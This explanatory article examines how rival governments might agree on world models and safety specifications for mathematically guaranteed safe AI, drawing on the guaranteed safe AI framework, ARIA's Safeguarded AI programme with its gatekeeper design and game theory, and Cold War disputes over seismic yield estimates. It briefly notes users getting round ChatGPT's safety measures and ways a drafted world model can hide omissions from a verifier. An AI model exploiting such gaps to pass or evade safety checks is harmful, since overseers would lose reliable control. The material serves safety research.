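# Negotiating shared world models and safety specifications between rival governments

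## What a mathematical safety guarantee rests on

A mathematical safety guarantee for an AI system is a proof that the system will stay within stated limits, or that the probability of its breaking them is below a stated number. Every such guarantee depends on two documents, one describing how the system's outputs affect the world and the other setting out which outcomes are acceptable. Changing either document can invalidate the guarantee, even if the system stays the same.

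Governments that distrust each other might want to rely on such guarantees, for instance under an agreement to run powerful AI only with a proof of safety. They would then have to agree on a description of the world, a definition of harm and a limit on how likely harm may be, and each would have reasons to suspect the other's draft. No two governments are publicly known to have negotiated a formal description of the world for this purpose. The nearest precedents come from fields such as nuclear test monitoring, climate science and cryptography, where rivals had to share a scientific model, a definition or a technical standard.

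### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, sets out the general scheme. It starts from the view that tests alone cannot justify high confidence that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. A self-driving car that goes a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

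A mathematical safety guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover both uncertainty that probabilities can express and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can responsibly assign a single probability. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, usually with an upper limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, it produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a simple, trusted program can check without searching for the proof again. A guarantee that falls short of certainty comes with a probability bound, an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

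In the formal version, a policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. If the set has only one member, it is an ordinary forecast. A set of several admissible distributions, called a credal set, represents Knightian uncertainty by leaving open which one is right. The specification ψ assigns a policy and a world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which can be the probability of a violation. A policy therefore has a safety score only under some model. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result is permissible, for example, at most 1 in 10,000.

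The definition also requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation. These criteria can take the form of a societal risk curve, which limits how often accidents of a given size may happen. The definition does not specify which society or who deliberates. Within one country, a parliament or regulator can settle these questions, but rival states have no shared parliament or regulator to do so.

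Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges goes by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
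| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts audit in full | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI composes and humans audit one by one |
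| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, levels in between include standard test suites and automated attacks, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

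These scales measure safety, but rivals would care just as much about whether each side can inspect the other's world model. A black-box simulator at level 1 is close to useless as a shared document, since neither government can see what it assumes. Level 3 is more promising, but the two sides would have to agree on whose experts do the audit. Level 4 looks like neutral ground because both governments accept the same physics, but, as Dalrymple's group concede in a footnote, physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. That depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to measure. At level 5 there is no world model to argue over. That can suit a sensor, and a single system may mix levels, but nobody can apply the same rigour to the behaviour of societies.

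### One laboratory and two world models

Suppose an AI system approves or rejects each order at an automated laboratory that makes DNA. Two rival governments, A and B, have agreed on a specification that the probability of an order contributing to an outbreak must be at most 1 in 10,000 a year, but each has its own world model. (The numbers here are invented.) Under A's model the probability is 2 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the limit. Under B's it is 3 in 10,000, three times the limit. The same system, serving the same customers, therefore passes under A's model and fails under B's.

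A single input can account for the whole fifteenfold difference between the two figures. Suppose that in both models, the chance that the AI approves a dangerous order in a given year is 1 in 100. The chance that such an order leads to an outbreak is 2 in 1,000 in A's model and 3 in 100 in B's. Multiplying the two chances in each model gives the totals above. The AI system affects only the first chance, on which the governments agree. They disagree about what happens after the parcel leaves the building: how well the customer can grow a pathogen, how fast it spreads, and how soon a health service reacts.

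The two governments can also sign the same specification and still disagree about what it means, because "contributes to" needs a formal definition. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues say that an event causes harm when it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better one. The writers of the model choose the default. Suppose that a customer refused by the laboratory can buy the same sequence from another supplier. Refusal would then have changed nothing, so by this definition the approval did no harm. Government A could therefore count very few outbreaks against the laboratory. Government B could answer that this rule excuses every supplier if each may point to the others.

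### What a checker can settle

Disputes about the proof itself are fairly easy to resolve. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one mechanically. Government B therefore doesn't need to trust A's engineers or the AI that found the proof, because B's programmers can write their own checker and run it on the certificate. If A's checker gives a different result, people from both sides can go through the code together.

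The checker confirms a conditional statement: if the world behaves as A's model describes, the probability of a violation is at most 2 in 100,000. Government B can accept the proof and still refuse to let the laboratory open. Its own experts can produce an equally valid certificate that assumes B's model and gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. The two theorems do not contradict each other, so further checking will not rule out either one, and the governments are left to dispute the model and the specification. The guarantee also assumes that the system in the laboratory is the one in the proof. B would need inspections to establish that, because the checker examines only a file.

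Dalrymple and colleagues think certificates can help parties with little trust in one another coordinate. They compare certificates to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify in part because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military use. The comparison works for the certificate, but it assumes the parties already have an agreed text to verify against. For AI, that text would have to include a model of the world.

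### How far proofs have come

Strong proofs of safety do not yet exist for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that quantitative methods are still neither common nor practical for frontier AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that edition, including researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so there is some agreement between Chinese and Western researchers, at least on the state of the art.

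Proofs have got further with the ordinary software around a model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) presents a machine-checked guarantee for one small agent framework that holds whatever the AI inside it attempts. The guarantee does not cover truthfulness or bugs in the underlying runtime and hardware. Proofs may also become easier to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and raises the possibility that AI coding agents will make it practical at scale. The British research agency ARIA has already redirected its programme on mathematical guarantees because of the speed of AI progress, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. If proofs became easier to produce, the premises would matter more, because establishing them would then be the harder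 part.

Verification also has limits in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes one that applies to any sound verification system whose theorems a computer could list, however much computing power is available. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar conclusion. These limits don't prevent a developer from designing one particular system so that a proof of its safety exists. But under any fixed rulebook some safe systems will fail to get a certificate, so rivals should treat a missing certificate as weak evidence of danger. A government whose safe system fails will suspect that the other side chose the rules to exclude it.

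### Who writes, who validates, who may amend

An agreement would have to assign three separate jobs, and it could give each to a different body.

Engineers can build a world model by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to give the best understanding of its assumptions. They doubt that it will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems. For those systems, a language model might write the world model as a program, or a learning system might infer it from data. A model of outbreaks would probably need such help, and the AI that drafts it may belong to one of the two governments. This would give that government power, because whoever writes the model decides what it includes. If the model has no variable for a customer who splits a dangerous sequence across several orders, it gives that customer a probability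 of zero, and the verifier cannot find the omission because it works only with the model as written. AI could also help the negotiators by generating cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers.

Validation means checking whether the model fits the world, and a good record of prediction is not enough to show that it does. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on learned world models, found that optimisation can favour the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model of the laboratory could therefore be right about nearly every order but wrong about the few that matter. The tests also depend on the type of model. A simulator built on physical equations may come with explicit conditions of validity, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. If A brings one type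 and B brings the other, the two simulators will need different tests.

It would take the governments a long time to learn from experience which model is right. Ten years without an outbreak has a probability of 99.98 per cent under A's model and 99.7 per cent under B's, so it would be only very weak evidence for A's model over B's. The governments would learn much more from a thousand such laboratories running for ten years, but they should then expect about three outbreaks if B is right.

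The last power, to amend the world model, may be the most contentious. Dalrymple et al. recommend that operators watch a running system for signs that its world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup ready. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or goes into a safe mode unless it passes again. Someone has to hold each of these powers. If A alone may amend the model, A can keep amending it until its laboratory passes. If every amendment needs both signatures, either government can keep an outdated model in force by doing nothing. A small amendment can also have a large effect. If one raises the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak from A's 2 in 1,000 to anything above 1 in 100, the laboratory has to close, even if the AI hasn't changed.

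### The objection that the world is too complex

Many of the doubts about this approach concern the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises one bluntly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be among the methods used, but thinks its advocates overclaim. He argues that a world model and a specification leave the problem unsolved ("you've just moved it around a bit") because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by saying what worries them and asking why it would or would not happen. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

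He also objects that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for tools to verify. The framework partly avoids this problem because a verifier may check each of the AI's outputs instead of its internals. In the laboratory, it would check each approval. These checks would still depend on a model of what DNA sequences do to people, so the complaint about microbiology still applies.

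Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a shaky model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. With one step a day and ε at one in a million, the allowance for error is about 3.6 in 10,000 a year, which is already over the laboratory's limit. For human behaviour, the model can specify a set of possible conduct and require the proof to hold for every member of it, which removes the need to predict what a given person will do. This makes the system less useful, because few orders can be approved if the set allows for a skilled poisoner behind every one.

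They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. That may be true, but the first accurate model might be inside one government's AI, in a form that the other government can neither read nor trust.

Their broadest reply is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative too, because a threat model is also a list of assumptions. Making beliefs explicit also helps A and B a good deal, because written models let them discover that they differ over one number, 2 in 1,000 against 3 in 100, when otherwise they could only accuse each other of recklessness or paranoia.

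Knowing where they differ does not tell the two governments who is right. Dalrymple's group was thinking of other safety-critical industries, where developers state their assumptions and a regulator, or society at large, can challenge them. A regulator can end the argument by refusing a licence. Rival governments have no one above them with that authority, and both have a stake in the answer. A gains from a low figure if it owns the laboratory, and B may gain from a high one that shuts a competitor down. Even honest experts could disagree, because the figure concerns an event too rare to measure. The model could record the disagreement as Knightian uncertainty, with a range from A's figure to B's. The verifier would then also return a range, from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000, with the limit inside it. If the whole range must lie below the limit, the more pessimistic government's figure always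 decides the result, and A is unlikely to accept that rule without something in return.

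## ARIA's plan for deciding specifications collectively

Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme of the British research agency ARIA. Its first plan set out who would write world models and specifications, who would check them, and why rival powers might accept the result. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme and was its first director.

His earlier design, the Open Agency Architecture, already provided for negotiation. It included a "bargaining solver" to find a compromise between stakeholders' preferences, and a stage of review by the stakeholders themselves. The ARIA programme made both ideas research topics for economists, lawyers and social scientists.

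### Who would write and check the models

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits. AI systems of roughly human ability would help scientists and engineers write the world model and the specification. Other AI systems would search for a proof, and a simple checker would confirm it. Human teams would audit the models, which Dalrymple calls the "root of trust" because every certificate relies on them.

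A version control system, like the ones programmers use, would hold the models and specifications. People would review each change before it took effect. This would help governments A and B with their dispute over the DNA laboratory. If A's engineers lowered the model's estimate of the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak, B could see when they did it and what reason they gave. But the two governments would still have to agree on who may approve a change.

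Dalrymple also wanted a modelling language that did not fix in advance what kinds of things the world contains. People could use it to write and combine differential equations, epidemic models and economic models, so that a lockdown in one model would change the demand for electricity in another. Two governments with different types of simulator could then at least express both simulators in this language and compare them.

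His example of a specification sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Doing nothing is a clear default, but the world model still determines what would follow from it, so A and B could go on arguing about whether another supplier would have filled a refused order.

Dalrymple saw a danger in his own method, because a way to make AI obey any specification will also work for one written without regard for the people it affects. He therefore wanted diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment, release or publication should go ahead.

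### Why rivals might agree

Dalrymple hoped scientists worldwide would agree that people could get the benefits of advanced AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued that rivals could then agree to follow this path if it took less than 15 years of research and if the guaranteed systems meanwhile yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

The argument rests on a game with two identical players. Each chooses either mainstream AI or safe AI, which comes with guarantees. An accident leaves both with nothing. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, and losing to it is worth 0.1. The probability of an accident is 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with safe AI. If only one player chooses safe AI, that player has a 5 per cent chance of winning.

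Safe AI costs its users some value, but only for a time. For T years they get a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would have earned them, and afterwards they get all of it. Over the whole future they keep the fraction

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each year by the American central bank's interest rate at the time. With T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9 per cent, α is about 66 per cent.

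The kind of game depends on α:

- **Deadlock** (α below about 0.28). Both players do better if both choose mainstream AI than if both choose safe AI, so they have nothing to agree on.
- **Prisoner's dilemma** (α between about 0.28 and 0.51). Both would gain if both chose safe AI, but each does better still by defecting, whatever the other does.
- **Stag hunt** (α above about 0.51). Safe AI is the best reply to safe AI, so an agreement can hold without outside enforcement. Mainstream AI is still the best reply to mainstream AI.

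A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The table gives the payoffs at four points. Dalrymple published the payoffs in the bottom row, and the others follow from his formulas. The inputs in the second row are invented.

| Years of research (T) | Value meanwhile (α₀) | Both safe | One defects: defector / other | Both mainstream | Game |
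|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| 20 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

The top row shows how Dalrymple thought safe AI was generally perceived in 2024. The third row shows how he thought a successful programme could change that perception, and the bottom row shows what he thought the reality would then be. The programme's demonstrations were supposed to change governments' beliefs about how much they would have to give up for safety, and so change the game they thought they were playing.

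The two headline conditions are rounded. If safe AI earns exactly 5 per cent of the value, the formulas give a stag hunt only when the research takes no more than about 14 years. At 15 years, safe AI has to earn nearly 9 per cent. The length of the research matters more than these earnings, because if it takes less than 13 years, the game is a stag hunt even if safe AI earns nothing during the research.

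An accessible edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes the stag hunt region inconsistently. It gives the region as 14 years or less and at least 50 per cent of the value, as if both had to hold, but then places a point at 10 years and 20 per cent inside it. The point is inside the region according to the formulas. The ranges seem to mark where the boundaries meet the edges of the chart, and between the edges a shorter wait makes up for a lower value.

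### What the game takes for granted

Cooperation is possible in a stag hunt, but each side must still expect the other to cooperate. With the payoffs in the bottom row, a government should choose safe AI only if it thinks the other is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. With the payoffs in the third row, which represent what governments would believe after a successful programme, the threshold is 87 per cent. Few rivals trust each other that much without inspections. Certificates that both sides could check would help, provided both accepted the model behind them.

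The players also have to agree that mainstream AI is very dangerous. Dalrymple did not estimate the 50 per cent chance of an accident from evidence. He chose it as the "minimally confident" value, using a mathematical argument about what to assume when one knows nothing. He also showed that the game changes with this number. In the ten-year case, a government that puts the risk below about 34 per cent is back in a prisoner's dilemma. A more patient government, with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, would be easier to persuade because its threshold is about 9 per cent. This weakens the argument considerably for rivals who disagree about AI risk, because they would need to agree on the probability of an accident before they had a reason to build a shared world model, and that probability is the kind of figure the model is supposed to supply.

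Dalrymple's assumption about the loser of the race matters just as much. He assumes that if safe AI wins, the loser gets at least 99 per cent as much as the winner, because he expects safe designs to serve many parties. This requires a specification that is fair to both. In the ten-year case, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the loser gets less than about half as much as the winner. In the 13-year case the threshold is about 86 per cent, so even a moderately one-sided specification could undo the agreement.

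### Money for deliberation and bargaining

ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4m (about 6 per cent of the programme's budget) for research on how to arrive at specifications that people would accept as legitimate. ARIA planned to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months, starting in March 2025, and set aside another £1m for later studies of the effects on society.

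In its call, ARIA asked for tools that let representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable levels of risk. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which nuclear power and aviation already use, and for bargaining methods that could handle "irreconcilable differences" between stakeholders. One suggestion was to have an AI explore the policies that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off, then find the one that carries out the bargain.

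ARIA's plan addresses differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. A and B disagree about the world model, and combining their preferences would not resolve that disagreement. The plan leaves such disagreements to the scientists who write and audit the world model, and it has no comparable procedure for scientists who answer to rival governments. ARIA's call for proposals listed how the technology should fit into "geopolitical structures" as one of several possible topics.

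ARIA chose six teams, with backgrounds in economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. Markus Brill leads one team, which works in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. His team set out to develop ways to elicit and combine stakeholders' views on risk thresholds and safety conditions.

### Open tools and chosen partners

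ARIA required the teams to publish openly and release their software as open source, partly for diplomatic reasons. The call's "ultimate vision" is that the tools would become a platform for a global assurance mechanism that many actors could use to verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple noted that even parties who distrust each other might check a system this way by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs still take a lot of computing power, though the amount is falling.

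He wanted the machine-learning work to stay secret because it could help people misuse AI, so a single organisation in Britain would carry it out under strict security. A foreign government could therefore have run the checker and read the published models, but not examined the AI that helped draft them. It would have had to rely on the human audit, and would surely have wanted its own auditors.

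Dalrymple also planned joint workshops, research visits and working groups with other countries, "particularly with interested ATAS-exempt countries". Britain uses the ATAS scheme to vet foreign students and researchers in subjects with military uses. It exempts citizens of the United States, the European Union and a few other countries, including Japan and South Korea, but not citizens of China or Russia. The preference did not formally exclude anyone, and Chinese researchers could still use whatever ARIA published. But the closest cooperation would have been among friendly states, so it would have provided little evidence about whether rivals could write a specification together. ARIA's programme is therefore a good example of how to plan for disagreement among stakeholders, but a much weaker one for disagreement among adversaries.

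### The change of course

ARIA had planned to make the largest single award, £18m, to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, but dropped that part in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no team worth funding. He wanted to work on better tools for mathematical assurance instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

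This also removed the first intended user of some of the work on collective decisions. ARIA had suggested that the machine-learning organisation could use the teams' mathematical theories as specifications for training the safety-verification AI, and could write the teams' decision procedures into its bylaws. About eight months after the teams were due to start work, no such organisation existed. Other laboratories could still adopt the procedures, but ARIA would not be paying them to do so.

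Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Her new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18m to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. It also gives up the original route to international agreement. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

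Faster progress in AI could also make cooperation easier in Dalrymple's game, because AI that is good at writing proofs could shorten the years of research. But the game has only two players, and it assumes that they can hold back mainstream AI if both decide to. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available as falsified. If anyone can download such a system, an agreement between two governments will not keep it out of use, whatever the game's payoffs. Better defences would then be useful whether or not the governments agree, which is a sensible reason for ARIA's new priority.

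Ammann keeps several parts of the old plan that would matter to rivals. She still wants diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and she still wants bargaining methods that work when the parties' attitudes to risk are only partly known. She also wants proofs to be portable, so that someone who did not produce a proof has good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. Her examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's component. Governments A and B would need the same assurance about the AI in the laboratory, but with much stronger protection against deliberate substitution.

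The new version control system should also help A and B. When two versions of a model conflict, Ammann wants the software to identify the constraint they violate, whereas ordinary tools show only which lines of text differ. That could show A and B which figure they dispute. For subjects such as epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence comes from many kinds of sources, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Such a checker could expose a contradiction in either government's outbreak model, but it would accept both 2 in 1,000 and 3 in 100 if each model were consistent.

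## The dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests

For more than a decade, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a correction to the formula for estimating a nuclear test's yield from seismic waves, while both said they were obeying the treaty that limited those yields. President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government had instruments at the other's test sites, so each had to estimate yields from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. The treaty limit worked like a safety specification, and the formula was the part of the world model used to judge whether a test met it.

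### How the limit came to depend on a formula

The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with seismology. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the figure because the defence secretary in Washington insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

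To improve measurements, the treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate to pursue a complete test ban instead, and some senators later hesitated to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange that would have reduced their doubts therefore did not take place until June 1988.

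### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. A station measures the largest swing A in the first few seconds and the duration T of one cycle, and calculates

m = log(A/T) + C

where C corrects for distance and the logarithm is to base 10. The average over many stations is the body-wave magnitude. Analysts then convert it into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a second formula:

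m = a + b log Y

Seismologists find the constants a and b by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government classified its values of a and b, so Moscow could not check the arithmetic behind an American accusation.

Nevada tests were a poor guide to the size of Soviet tests. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves strongly. An explosion there therefore looks much larger on distant seismometers than one of the same size in Nevada.

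Suppose stations record a magnitude of 6.1 from Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula equivalent to m = 3.96 + 0.80 log Y, which puts the yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the treaty limit. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, fitted m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y for Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site where the largest tests under the treaty took place. His formula gives about 110 kilotons, so the same signal could indicate either a gross violation or a test well within the limit.

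Another published formula for the Kazakh site, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, gives about 160 kilotons. Part of the difference probably comes from the magnitudes, because seismologists select and correct station readings differently. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* reports that magnitudes from a fixed network of stations fit the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s very well, and stresses the importance of keeping the method stable over decades. Even if two governments agreed on a and b, they would therefore still have to agree on how to measure m.

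### The evidence for a correction

American officials had reason to doubt the Nevada formula well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons. The simplest remedy was to subtract a fixed amount, known as the bias correction, from each Soviet magnitude before using the formula. The dispute was about how large the correction should be.

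One way to estimate the yields was to use Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. One formula can therefore convert their magnitudes into yields for explosions in hard rock at many sites. In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University published carefully calibrated P-wave and surface-wave magnitudes for 33 Soviet explosions. When Evernden and Marsh converted these into yields, the P-wave results were three to four times as large as the surface-wave results. A correction of 0.35 made the two agree for the Soviet Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya, while 0.45 worked better for Kazakhstan.

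Another check used the Soviet Union's own published seismological bulletins, which for decades had listed the arrival times of P waves at a station near the Kazakh site. Waves that arrive late have usually lost energy on the way, so these times indicate how well the local rock transmits them. This method gave a correction of 0.45 for the site.

Evernden and Marsh found less direct support in weapons design. American intelligence had estimated, without using seismic data, that some new Soviet missile warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large Arctic tests before 1976, and Evernden and Marsh knew of no purpose for Soviet warheads of that size. A correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons. They also showed that a correction of about 0.4 made the early Soviet test programme resemble the American one. This evidence is weaker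 because it depends on Soviet designers having worked much as American designers did.

The table applies their Nevada formula to three Soviet magnitudes to show how much the estimated size of a test depended on the correction. The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 and about 6.2 a few years later.

| Correction | Yield at 5.8 | Yield at 6.1 | Yield at 6.2 |
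|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 470 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.2 | 110 kt | 270 kt | 350 kt |
| 0.35 | 73 kt | 170 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 130 kt | 170 kt |

Even with a correction of 0.45, five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, so the evidence did not quite clear the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh thought that further seismological details would explain the excess, and that tests at 175 kilotons would bring no technical advantage over tests at 150. Sykes and his colleagues, combining P waves with surface waves where possible, calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986.

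### Washington's correction and its accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields far above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration later protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the official figure at 0.2 magnitude units and say the government never explained it. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure it was not underestimating Soviet tests.

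Such caution is a reasonable policy, since a missed violation may do more harm than a false accusation, but the panel wrongly built it into what looked like a factual estimate about the rock. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based largely on yield estimates that this small correction had inflated. If the panel had kept its best estimate of the rock separate from the margin of safety, officials could have seen how much of the apparent excess came from caution.

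The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave the opposite account in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), arguing that the Carter administration had introduced the correction because it did not want to challenge Moscow. The timing made this plausible. Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, yet the government accepted a correction only after the uncorrected formula had produced awkward results. But a political motive would not make the correction wrong, and the seismic evidence suggests it was too small. A government that changes its model after an unwelcome result will nearly always seem to have done so to get rid of the result, so rules for amendments are more credible if both parties agree on them before such a result arises.

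The foundation's better argument did not depend on the size of the correction. Seismic waves from tests at the same site pass through much the same rock, so analysts can compare the tests whatever the bias is. Within about a year of the change in method, Soviet yields at Shagan River had nearly doubled. If the later tests were at 150 kilotons, the earlier ones must have been below 75, and the foundation found it hard to believe that Moscow had stayed so far below the limit for almost three years.

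Other explanations were possible. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, mentions that testing at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. Neither explanation proves compliance, but the foundation's conclusion that the later tests reached 300 kilotons or more has not held up well. Sykes later calculated a yield of 193 kilotons for the largest underground explosion ever conducted at Shagan River, which took place in July 1973, before the treaty existed.

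### The meaning of a factor of two

Government witnesses told Congress that seismic estimates of Soviet yields had a "factor of 2" uncertainty. This means that if a test has a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of measurements will fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department official said that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine call this a misrepresentation. That is slightly unfair, because the Office of Technology Assessment describes the range in much the same way, but it was a mistake to treat the whole range as an opportunity to cheat.

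A state cannot choose the direction of the random error in a measurement. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600. A 200-kiloton test, a more modest violation, would have about a one in five chance of being measured at 150 or below, but the chance that five such tests in a row would all be measured that low is only about 4 in 10,000.

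Compliant tests at the 150-kiloton limit would also appear to exceed it about half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. The office concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. This conclusion was not wholly independent of the critics, because Sykes sat on the office's advisory panel and Evernden took part in its workshops. But the office drew on statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet case.

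Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a side that knows the other's formula always errs in the same direction can exploit the error. The Soviet Union knew the yields of its own tests, so it could in principle have worked out the bias in the American formula. The United States therefore had a legitimate reason for concern. The remedy was calibration, which means comparing the seismic signal from an explosion with a separate measurement of its yield.

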